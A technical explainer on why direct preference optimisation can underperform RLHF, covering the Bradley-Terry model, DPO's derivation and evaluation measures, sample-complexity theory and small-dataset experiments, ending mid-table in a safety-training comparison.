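# When direct preference optimisation underperforms: small datasets, indistinguishable log-probabilities and conversation-level preferences

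## What does direct preference optimisation do, and how can one tell that it is failing?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and DPO adjusts the model so that the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs a second model to score responses and a reinforcement-learning loop to act on the scores. DPO instead computes its training signal with one formula that takes four numbers per comparison.

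DPO can underperform when it has too few comparisons to learn from. It can also struggle when the model assigns such similar token probabilities to the two responses in a pair that training can hardly move them apart. And it is poorly suited to judgements that cover a whole conversation without identifying which replies led to them.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. This product is tiny, so researchers use its natural logarithm, called the sequence log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a sequence log-probability of about −100. The unit is the nat, and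 a response that gains one nat becomes about 2.7 times as probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, from the AI company Anthropic, contains 170,000 dialogues. Each ends in two alternative replies and a label that shows which one a human preferred, but not by how much.

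To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / (exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two units higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO makes use of this.

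This is a stronger assumption than it looks. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The odds multiply (1.5 times 2.33 is 3.5), so under the model they must choose A over C 77.8% of the time. Real choices may not fit this pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that people can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. But the usual form of RLHF makes the same assumption, so the assumption's faults alone cannot explain why DPO would do worse than RLHF.

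### RLHF in two stages

Both methods normally begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses. RLHF then proceeds in two stages.

In the first, developers train a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a response. They adjust it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which means minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the pairs.

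In the second stage the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this would push the policy towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or towards one high-scoring answer repeated for ever. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Write π(y|x) for the policy's probability of response y given prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the reference model's. The policy should then maximise, on average over the responses it generates:

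r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The setting β (beta) controls how strongly training penalises this divergence.

### Removing the reward model

The derivation of DPO starts from the fact that this second stage has an exact solution on paper. Flip the sign of the objective and divide by β. The task is now to minimise the average of

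log( π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

The denominator is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all possible responses these products do not add up to one, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, called Z(x), repairs that. The quantity to minimise is then a KL divergence plus a constant that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is:

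π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

(Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, goes through the algebra line by line.) As a recipe this is useless, since Z(x) is a sum over every response that anyone could write. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference. (Two whole conversations, in which the user's messages differ, do not offer this cancellation so cheaply.) Put the policy in training in place of the ideal one, ask for the observed choices to be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

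loss = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began. The margin is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. So DPO still fits a reward model to the pairs, but that reward model is the policy itself, measured relative to its frozen copy.

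In its original form, DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, often written by another model. It leaves out the step in which the policy writes new responses and gets them scored.

### One pair in numbers

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters alters the loss fastest. For DPO it is:

gradient = −β · w · ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ), where w = σ(−margin)

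Each training step moves against this gradient, pushing the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight w scales this push for each pair. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and w is one half for every pair, however much the responses differ. Later, w shrinks as a pair's margin grows, and it is above one half for pairs with a negative margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

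With β = 0.1, the margin starts at zero and the loss at −log σ(0) = ln 2 = 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the implicit rewards become +0.5 and −0.5, the margin becomes 1, and the loss falls to −log σ(1) = 0.313. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The preferred response is now about 148 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 1/148 as probable, so the ratio between them has changed by a factor of about 22,000. At β = 0.1, that change corresponds to only a 73% predicted chance that a judge would choose the preferred response.

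Beta thus sets how far the probabilities must move to express a given preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the result of perfect training. If a share α of raters prefers y⁺, the ratio of its probability to the other response's ends at the reference model's ratio multiplied by (α/(1 − α)) to the power 1/β. If four in five raters prefer y⁺, α/(1 − α) is 4, so the ratio grows fourfold at β = 1 and by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, at β = 0.1. Most datasets, however, record only one verdict per pair. Taken literally, that means α = 1, in which case the ratio has no finite limit and the loss keeps falling as the margin widens.

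β therefore restrains the policy less than its role in RLHF suggests. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but Raheja and Pochhi stress that the KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy during training. They see this as a reason why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. In practice, much of the restraint comes from the learning rate and from when training is stopped.

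Values of β also mean little without knowing the exact loss. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, gives β = 25 for one stage and 0.1 for another. The first stage divided each log-probability by the length of the response, so the two settings are equivalent for a 250-token response.

### Where developers use DPO

The first results, on models that are small by today's standards, were encouraging. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts. A judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. By late 2023, open models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 had made the method popular.

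In 2025 and 2026, DPO is mostly one training stage among several. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual stages after pretraining on web text. *Olmo 3* (2025) used DPO to improve an open model's reasoning by contrasting a strong model's responses with a weak model's. Only 10,000 of its 260,000 DPO pairs were multi-turn conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

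Xu and colleagues relied partly on online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses during training and a judge model picks the best and worst. They used only online DPO for their 8-billion-parameter model. With the 70-billion-parameter model, this led to short, brittle answers until they added a stage of ordinary DPO before it. Preference training raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger.

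Small runs are also common, since OpenAI offers DPO as a service. For example, the experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) include runs on GPT-4.1 mini with 438 pairs per pass through the data. Leading laboratories seem to rely on DPO less. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls DPO a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and explains that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance.

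### How to tell whether a run has worked

One can compare a DPO run with its starting checkpoint or with what RLHF would have produced from the same pairs. Either way, whether the run counts as failing depends on the measure, and researchers use at least six. The table applies them to a single pair with β = 0.1. The reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, which is normal when the preferred response is longer.

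| Measure | Definition | At the start | Preferred +5, rejected −5 | Preferred −5, rejected −15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | −log σ(margin) | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive margin | Tie | Correct | Correct |
| Log-probability of the preferred response | Sum over its tokens | −120 | −115 | −125 |
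| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Win rate | How often a judge prefers the model's generated answers to those of a comparison model | Needs new answers | Needs new answers | Needs new answers |

The last two columns have the same loss and the same margin, but in one of them the preferred response has become less probable than it was before training. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it does not show up in the loss curve.

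The pair stays in the wrong order in both columns because the policy began 20 nats behind. Training must make up all 20 to correct the order, which takes a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. Chen and colleagues prove that a pair on which the reference model is wrong by c nats reaches the right order only once its loss falls to −log σ(βc). For a gap of 50 nats, that is 0.007. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Anthropic dialogues and stopped when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest. The margins had grown steadily, but fewer than 10% of the training pairs that started in the wrong order had been corrected. On another dataset, Zephyr 7B, which its developers had already trained with DPO, ranked 42% of pairs correctly, where a perfect solution of the same objective would typically have reached 99%. Those models are old now, but the threshold follows from the algebra of the loss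 and applies to any model.

A low ranking accuracy does not necessarily mean that DPO has failed. Longer responses have lower probabilities whatever their merit, and a model in use will probably write neither of the two responses being compared. Chen and colleagues themselves do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It is better read as a measure of how far training has reversed the reference model's ranking of the responses.

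Win rate comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know. It is the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison model's, averaged over prompts and both models' answers. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, up to a rescaling of the judge's preference probabilities, it is the only measure that accounts for both which answers people prefer and how often the model produces them. The DPO loss does not account for how often the model produces an answer. Training can correct the order of two stored responses while shifting probability towards a third that is worse than either and absent from the data. The loss then improves while the win rate drops. Even using fresh samples from the current policy does not guarantee that the loss and win rate improve together.

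Win rate and ranking accuracy diverged in the Pythia experiments. They rose together early in training, but as the model moved further from its starting point, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Loss on the test data also kept falling, so a developer watching for ordinary overfitting would have seen nothing wrong.

Win rates also have a weakness, because they depend on the judge and on how the judge is prompted. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, human raters chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time with one prompt and 54% with another that also asked for concision, so changing the prompt reversed which method won.

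One case shows why it helps to look at several measures, and that a disappointing run may have none of the three causes named at the outset. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes applying DPO to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". The run converged, but the resulting model scored lower on benchmarks than the checkpoint it started from. The same recipe had not caused this problem on a model without experts. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, which they had tuned for much higher learning rates. Switching these mechanisms off cut the share of tokens that went to a different top expert than before DPO from 54% to 5%, and DPO then improved the answers without harming reasoning. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have kept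 a damaged model, and Zhang and Ranganath advise choosing checkpoints by a measure other than the loss, preferably the win rate.

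## Why can DPO need more preference pairs than a reward model does?

DPO and RLHF learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that the two methods produce equally good policies if the pairs are unlimited and both models are flexible enough to express the right answer. Any gap must therefore come from limited data or limited models. They argue that DPO can need more data because a policy has to learn something more complicated than a reward model does, even when the underlying preference is simple.

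### Scoring a finished response and choosing the next token

A reward model reads a finished response and outputs one number. A policy writes one token at a time, so its probabilities at each step have to reflect how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. Written token by token, the ideal policy from the derivation of DPO is:

π\*(token | text so far) ∝ π₀(token | text so far) · exp(q/β)

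Here q is the value of choosing that token. For the last token of a response, q is simply the reward r(x, y). For every earlier token it depends on the tokens that could follow:

q = β log( average of exp(q_next/β) over next tokens drawn from π₀ )

This is a soft average that gives more weight to the best continuations. It depends on the reference model, because the average runs over what that model would write next.

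Suppose a response has two tokens and β = 1. The reward depends only on the second token, and is 2 if that token is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference model gets the second token right 90% of the time after opening with A, but only 10% of the time after opening with B. The value of A is log(0.9e² + 0.1) = 1.91 and the value of B is log(0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.49. The ideal policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e^1.42, or about 4.

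A reward model's score need not depend on the first token, but the policy has to favour A by an amount that depends on what the reference model tends to generate. A different reference model would change this amount even if the reward stayed the same.

### A task with two tokens

Shi and colleagues use linear models to compare how many pairs the reward model and the policy need. Each token in its context has d numerical features, which represent the last hidden layer of a language model, and training estimates one weight per feature. When a whole response is treated as a single item, the reward model and the policy have the same ideal weights and need the same number of pairs. The numbers differ only when the policy has to produce tokens one after another.

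In their task every response consists of two tokens, a and b, with the reward

r(a, b) = β · u·ψ(a) + β · ψ₁(a, b)

The vector ψ(a) holds the first token's features, and u holds their weights. The reward is sparse, meaning that only k of these weights are nonzero. The second token affects the reward through a single feature, ψ₁, which Shi and colleagues construct as ψ₁(b) + v·ψ(a), where the weights v involve all d features of the first token.

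The reward model takes both tokens as input and is given the value of ψ₁, so it only has to learn the k non-zero weights in u. The policy chooses the second token after the first is fixed, so the term v·ψ(a) adds the same amount to the score of every candidate b and cancels when the scores are normalised into probabilities. The policy has to account for that term when it chooses the first token instead. The ideal weights for that choice are u + v, so the policy has to learn d non-zero weights rather than k.

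The error here is the average squared difference between the true and the estimated margins over the n training pairs. Leaving out constants, the rates are:

- DPO: d/n
- a reward model restricted to the best k features: k log d / n
- a reward model with a penalty on the size of its weights: √(k log d / n)

The factor log d comes from having to find out which features matter. The two reward-model rates come from *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, in which Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) adapted results on recovering sparse signals. They also found that a reward model on top of frozen features could be effective using only 4.2% to 7.5% of those features.

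Suppose the reward depends on k = 50 of d = 1,000 features, so k log d is about 345. With all hidden constants set to one, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 pairs for DPO and about 3,450 for the reward model with the best 50 features. If only 10 features mattered, the reward model would need about 690, so its advantage depends heavily on how sparse the reward is. If 5% of the features matter, DPO needs 2.9 times as many pairs as the reward model with 1,000 features and 2.2 times as many with 10,000, so the advantage shrinks slowly as models get wider.

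### What the theorem proves about small datasets

An upper bound on DPO's error guarantees that DPO does no worse than that bound. Showing that DPO does worse than another method requires a lower bound on its error. The lower bound in the theorem holds only when n, the number of preference pairs, is of order d² log d, because Shi and colleagues assume features that spread thinly over all d directions, which makes each direction hard to measure. With d = 1,000, that comes to 6.9 million pairs, about 40 times as many as the Anthropic dialogues contain.

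Restricting to the best k features is also a problem in practice, because a brute-force search for the best 50 features out of 1,000 would have to try about 10⁸⁵ sets. The penalty on the weights avoids this search, but its guaranteed rate is much slower.

| Pairs | Reward model, best 50 features | Reward model, weight penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | at most 0.17 | at most 0.42 | at most 0.50 |
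| 10,000 | at most 0.035 | at most 0.19 | at most 0.10 |
| 6.9 million | at most 0.00005 | at most 0.0071 | about 0.00014 |

(These again have d = 1,000, k = 50 and constants of one.)

The theorem proves that DPO is worse than another estimator only in the last row, where DPO's error is about three times that of an estimator that is infeasible to run by brute force. The tractable estimator's guarantee at that point is √k/d, about 49 times larger than DPO's error. This guarantee is smaller than DPO's only below roughly 2,900 pairs, where the theorem doesn't rule out DPO doing better than its own guarantee. The theorem doesn't apply when there are fewer pairs than features, because it assumes the data can determine every weight.

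So the theorem does not prove that DPO is worse on small datasets. DPO is unlikely to become more accurate with less data, but the proof does not give a useful estimate of how inaccurate it is.

The advantage also requires an estimator that looks for sparsity, whereas developers normally train reward models by plain maximum likelihood, which has the same d/n guarantee as DPO. The lower bound treats the weights v as unknown, although they are built into the features that the reward model uses. An estimator for the policy that took v from the features could apparently subtract it and search for a sparse remainder, but this would in effect be fitting the reward first. Finally, the theorems cover only two tokens.

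Shi and colleagues also prove bounds on how far the final policies fall short of the optimum, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. RLHF's shortfall is at most √(k log d / n) · √d with the best k features, while DPO's is at least d²/n in the worst case, again for n of order d² log d. In the example above, these bounds are 0.22 and 0.14 at 6.9 million pairs, so they don't show that RLHF does better. They do show it if the reward is much sparser, for instance with k = 10, but never for the tractable estimator.

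*DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a method that trains a reward model first, cites this analysis as motivation but calls its separation results "deliberately stylized" and does not conclude that reward models always do better. That caution seems right. The argument about token values is general and gives good reason to expect DPO to need more pairs, but experiments are needed to determine how many more.

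### The experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs

Shi and colleagues ran an experiment on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses. Each preference pair in the dataset has two labels, one for which response is better and one for which is safer. For each type of label, they cut the training set to between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs and trained two models from the same checkpoint, one with DPO and one as a reward model. The reward model had a linear output layer instead of the layer that predicts tokens. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

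All models reached at least 85% accuracy on their own training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, for both kinds of label. The theory predicts this pattern, although the theorem does not settle what happens at these dataset sizes.

The experiment was still small. It used GPT-2-large, a model from 2019, and both methods shared nearly all their training settings, which the team had not tuned extensively. A learning rate that suits a new output layer may not suit DPO. The experiment also measured how well each model judges pairs, not how well a policy writes. Nothing in the described set-up pushed the reward model towards sparse weights, so the result supports the general claim more than the specific mechanism in the proof.

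Another possible explanation is that DPO learns the wrong thing from its preference pairs, which more pairs of the same kind would not necessarily fix. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models, the type DPO trains, with explicit ones. They used the same data, loss and language model for both, so that only the way of computing the reward differed. The implicit models did worse on new examples, especially ones unlike the training data. The main reason the researchers found is that implicit models rely more on superficial cues in the tokens, whereas explicit ones work from the language model's internal representation of the text. The two explanations are compatible, and the GPT-2 experiment cannot distinguish between them.

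### When DPO does as well or better

Limited models can favour either method. Shi and colleagues work through the possible cases with unlimited data, so that sample size plays no part.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the ideal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win, but they are equal if both models can express the same rewards |

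An example with three possible responses shows how RLHF outperforms DPO when the policy is too limited. Two are good, with a reward of 12 each, and one is bad, with a reward of 0. The policy has a single parameter, which shifts probability between the two good responses, and the bad one's features lie exactly halfway between theirs. When the parameter is at its midpoint, each response has a probability of one third. Moving it far in either direction gives one good response a probability of 87%, the bad one 12% and the other good one 2%.

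DPO leaves the dial in the middle. Comparisons between the good responses are ties, which pull it to the centre, and the comparisons that each good response wins against the bad one pull it in opposite directions and cancel out. RLHF with the correct reward takes into account how much bad text each setting produces, and turns the dial to one side. At β = 1, the RLHF policy scores 9.9 after the KL penalty and the DPO policy scores 8. Online DPO also leaves the dial in the middle.

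If the reward model has the same limitation instead and the policy is flexible, the best the reward model can do is give all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference model unchanged. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, so it recovers the ideal policy.

Even a more flexible reward model can hurt when the reward model and the policy are both too limited and do not match each other. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the more flexible reward model leads RLHF to push a constrained policy further in a bad direction than DPO would.

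They also tested these cases on GPT-2-large, comparing RLHF with online DPO on 10,000 prompts. They used scores from a ready-made harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with a weak policy and the true reward, while DPO did better with a full policy and a weak reward model. DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to an especially poor reward model. When neither was weakened, RLHF moved ahead of DPO as they scaled up the rewards. The results fit the table, but the researchers chose the handicaps to match its cells and used a simpler regression loss instead of PPO.

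It is harder to say which cell a real project falls into. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the limited model, since token values are harder to express than rewards, and this favours RLHF. But developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. A weak reward model may also explain some of DPO's early success. Shi and colleagues point out that in one experiment in the original DPO paper, where DPO beat PPO, the reward model was a GPT-2-large trained for only three passes. In later work with the Tülu 2 models, PPO could beat DPO when PPO had a good reward model.

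*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical literature, also concludes that the better choice depends on the circumstances. It favours an explicit reward model when pairs are scarce or the modelling assumptions are doubtful, and DPO when the policy is flexible enough to capture the preferences.

### Earlier bounds and the role of β

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had already compared the two methods with linear models, treating each response as a single item. It measured how far a policy falls short of the highest achievable reward. For both methods, the shortfall includes the same term for the pull of the reference model. The rest is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of features in the reward model and the policy.

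DPO's bound starts higher than RLHF's but shrinks faster as pairs accumulate. If both models have d features, the two bounds cross at n = d/β² pairs. For 1,000 features, that means 1,000 pairs at β = 1 and 100,000 at β = 0.1, a common setting. With the same 1,000 features, 10,000 pairs and β = 0.1, the bounds are 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO.

Part of this gap comes from how β is tuned. Nika and colleagues show that the best choice for DPO is β = √(d_P/n), where d_P is the number of policy features and n is the number of preference pairs. This gives DPO a bound of √(d_P/n), the same as RLHF's if the reward model and policy have equally many features. β should therefore be larger for smaller datasets. With about 1,000 policy features, it should be about 0.32 for 10,000 pairs and 0.03 for a million. The rest of the gap comes from the difference in the number of features, which favours RLHF whenever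 the reward is simpler than the policy.

Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF has a smaller shortfall than DPO when there are fewer pairs than features, which they consider the usual situation for large language models. Their bound for DPO requires a minimum number of pairs, so it too does not cover the smallest datasets. They also find the advantage for DPO shown in the table above. If the reward model cannot express the true reward, RLHF's shortfall includes a constant that more data cannot remove, while DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering β as data grows.

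### Errors that more pairs cannot remove

All these results assume that the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It splits DPO's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest that any predictor could reach, into parts. One comes from a network too small to express the best scores, one from having a finite number of pairs, and one from preferences that no single score per response can represent.

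Wills and colleagues measure this last part using the log-odds of each preference. If every response has a score, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Under the model, they should then choose A over C 77.8% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the sum is 0.41 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.85. No set of scores fits these preferences, even though they contain no cycle, since people usually prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The triangle-curl is the square of this sum, averaged over random triples of responses.

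The triangle-curl raises the lowest loss that DPO can reach by at most 1/24 of its value. If the average square were 0.85², or 0.72, that limit would be 0.03, which is small compared with the starting loss of 0.693. When all preference probabilities stay clear of 0 and 1 and the scores are bounded, the increase also has a proven minimum proportional to the triangle-curl. More pairs or a larger network can't reduce the increase below that minimum, and the same is true for RLHF's reward model.

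At these dataset sizes, the error from limited data is the larger part. Its bound has two terms, one for the network's flexibility and one for chance variation in which pairs are sampled. With scores limited to between −1 and 1 and a confidence of 95%, the second term alone is 0.58 for 100 pairs, 0.18 for 1,000 and 0.06 for 9,000. These are worst-case guarantees and real errors may be much lower, but at 100 pairs the guarantee is almost uninformative. A larger network reduces the error from limited capacity but can increase the error from limited data, and Wills and colleagues leave open how to choose a network size for a given number of pairs.

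Their bounds apply to the loss and the implicit-reward accuracy, not to the quality of generated answers. They also don't yet have a way to estimate the triangle-curl from data. That would require more verdicts per pair than most datasets contain, because a single verdict isn't enough to distinguish a 60% preference from a 78% one.

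## What happens when DPO is trained on tens, hundreds or a few thousand pairs?

When each pair has only one label, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margins. This is especially likely with small datasets, because a large model can fit each of a few hundred labels separately. In experiments on small datasets, however, some runs barely changed the model and one made it worse, while others did about as well as runs on far more data.

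### How one label per pair leads to overfitting

Suppose 70% of people would prefer the first of two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal margin is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. DPO would reach this margin if the dataset held ten judgements of this pair, seven for the first response and three for the second. The seven push the margin up with a weight of σ(−margin) each, and the three push it down with a weight of σ(margin) each, so the two sides balance at 0.85.

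With a single verdict, nothing pushes back:

| Margin | Predicted share preferring the first response | Change in log-ratio at β = 0.1 | Loss on the single verdict | Average loss on verdicts from new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 8.5 nats | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 18 nats | 0.153 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 95% | 30 nats | 0.049 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50 nats | 0.007 | 1.507 |

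In the table, the training loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The loss on new raters' verdicts is lowest at a margin of 0.85, and by 1.8 the model predicts those verdicts no better than it did before training. Three times in ten, the one recorded verdict will come from the minority, and training will then drive the margin towards minus infinity.

A larger β does not fix this, because the loss has no minimum for any value of β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the problem as DPO overfitting near-certain preferences, which weakens the effect of the KL penalty.

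Real training fits many pairs with one set of parameters, which can stop the margins from growing indefinitely. If a dataset contains thousands of similar comparisons and raters disagree about some of them, the opposing labels pull the shared parameters in opposite directions and the margins settle at finite values. A few pairs limit the margins much less. In a linear model with fewer pairs than features, some set of weights will rank every pair correctly unless some pairs nearly duplicate others. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss further.

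RLHF has an extra safeguard in its separate reward model. A reward model trained on the same labels can also exaggerate its scores, but the scores are finite once its training stops, and RLHF's second stage balances them against the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the separate reward model as an important source of regularisation. Without it, DPO can drift towards a policy that always gives the same answer.

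### Experiments in which small sets helped little

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used the smallest preference sets. The study trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to write the last eleven lines of a Shakespeare sonnet given the first three. In each preference pair, Shakespeare's own continuation was the preferred response and one of the model's attempts was the rejected one. The study scored the output with chrF, which measures its overlap with the original in short character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

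| Pairs | Distinct prompts | Best score after DPO | Gain over supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 65 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 0 |

The model trained on 325 pairs scored best before its first DPO update. Its training data had five rejected continuations for each of 65 prompts, and Feng and Yang think this repetition made training unstable.

The two gains are weak evidence that DPO worked. The development set had 12 poems, and the fine-tuned model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 when generation was repeated with different random seeds. The runs with 65 prompts also set aside half the poems for DPO, which lowered their starting score to 41.46. DPO on 65 pairs raised it to 41.74, almost exactly the score that the other run had reached through supervised fine-tuning on all the poems, before any DPO. The loss that Feng and Yang print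 also omits the reference model, so these runs tested a close variant of DPO.

A shortage of pairs may not be the main reason for the small gains. On a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, DPO raised accuracy only from 89.87% to 90.05%, even with 283,011 training examples.

In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) used DPO to improve a 7-billion-parameter model that detects polarising social media posts. They compared 721 automatically generated pairs with the 330 left after removing duplicates and pairs with unsuitable length ratios. The test set had 1,452 posts. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

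| Training | Macro-F1 | Polarising posts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.7795 | 158 | 137 |
| With DPO on 330 pairs | 0.7889 | 132 | 155 |
| With DPO on 721 pairs | 0.7637 | 64 | 274 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop with 721 pairs to noise in the data, but the number of pairs and their quality changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A simpler explanation may be that DPO learned the preferences well, but they did not match what F1 rewards. The researchers had ranked a correct answer above a false alarm and a false alarm above a missed post, because they considered misses more harmful. Consistent with that ranking, training on the larger set cut misses by more than half but doubled the false alarms.

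*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026), a safety study, covers the widest range of dataset sizes. Guan, Chen and Pan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 to 63,094 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that Shi and colleagues also used. They compared DPO with activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it generates text, without changing its parameters. Two of the steering methods add a fixed direction to the activations. A third, Flow, trains a small network to move activations typical of unsafe answers towards those typical of safe ones.

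The measure was how often the model gave usable help with a harmful request when the prompt tried to suppress refusals. This rate was 34.9% before any intervention. Each filtered pair contains one safe and one unsafe response.

| Pairs | DPO, unfiltered pairs | DPO, filtered pairs | Flow, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% | 27.6% |
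| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,000 (5,406 if filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% | 25.6% |

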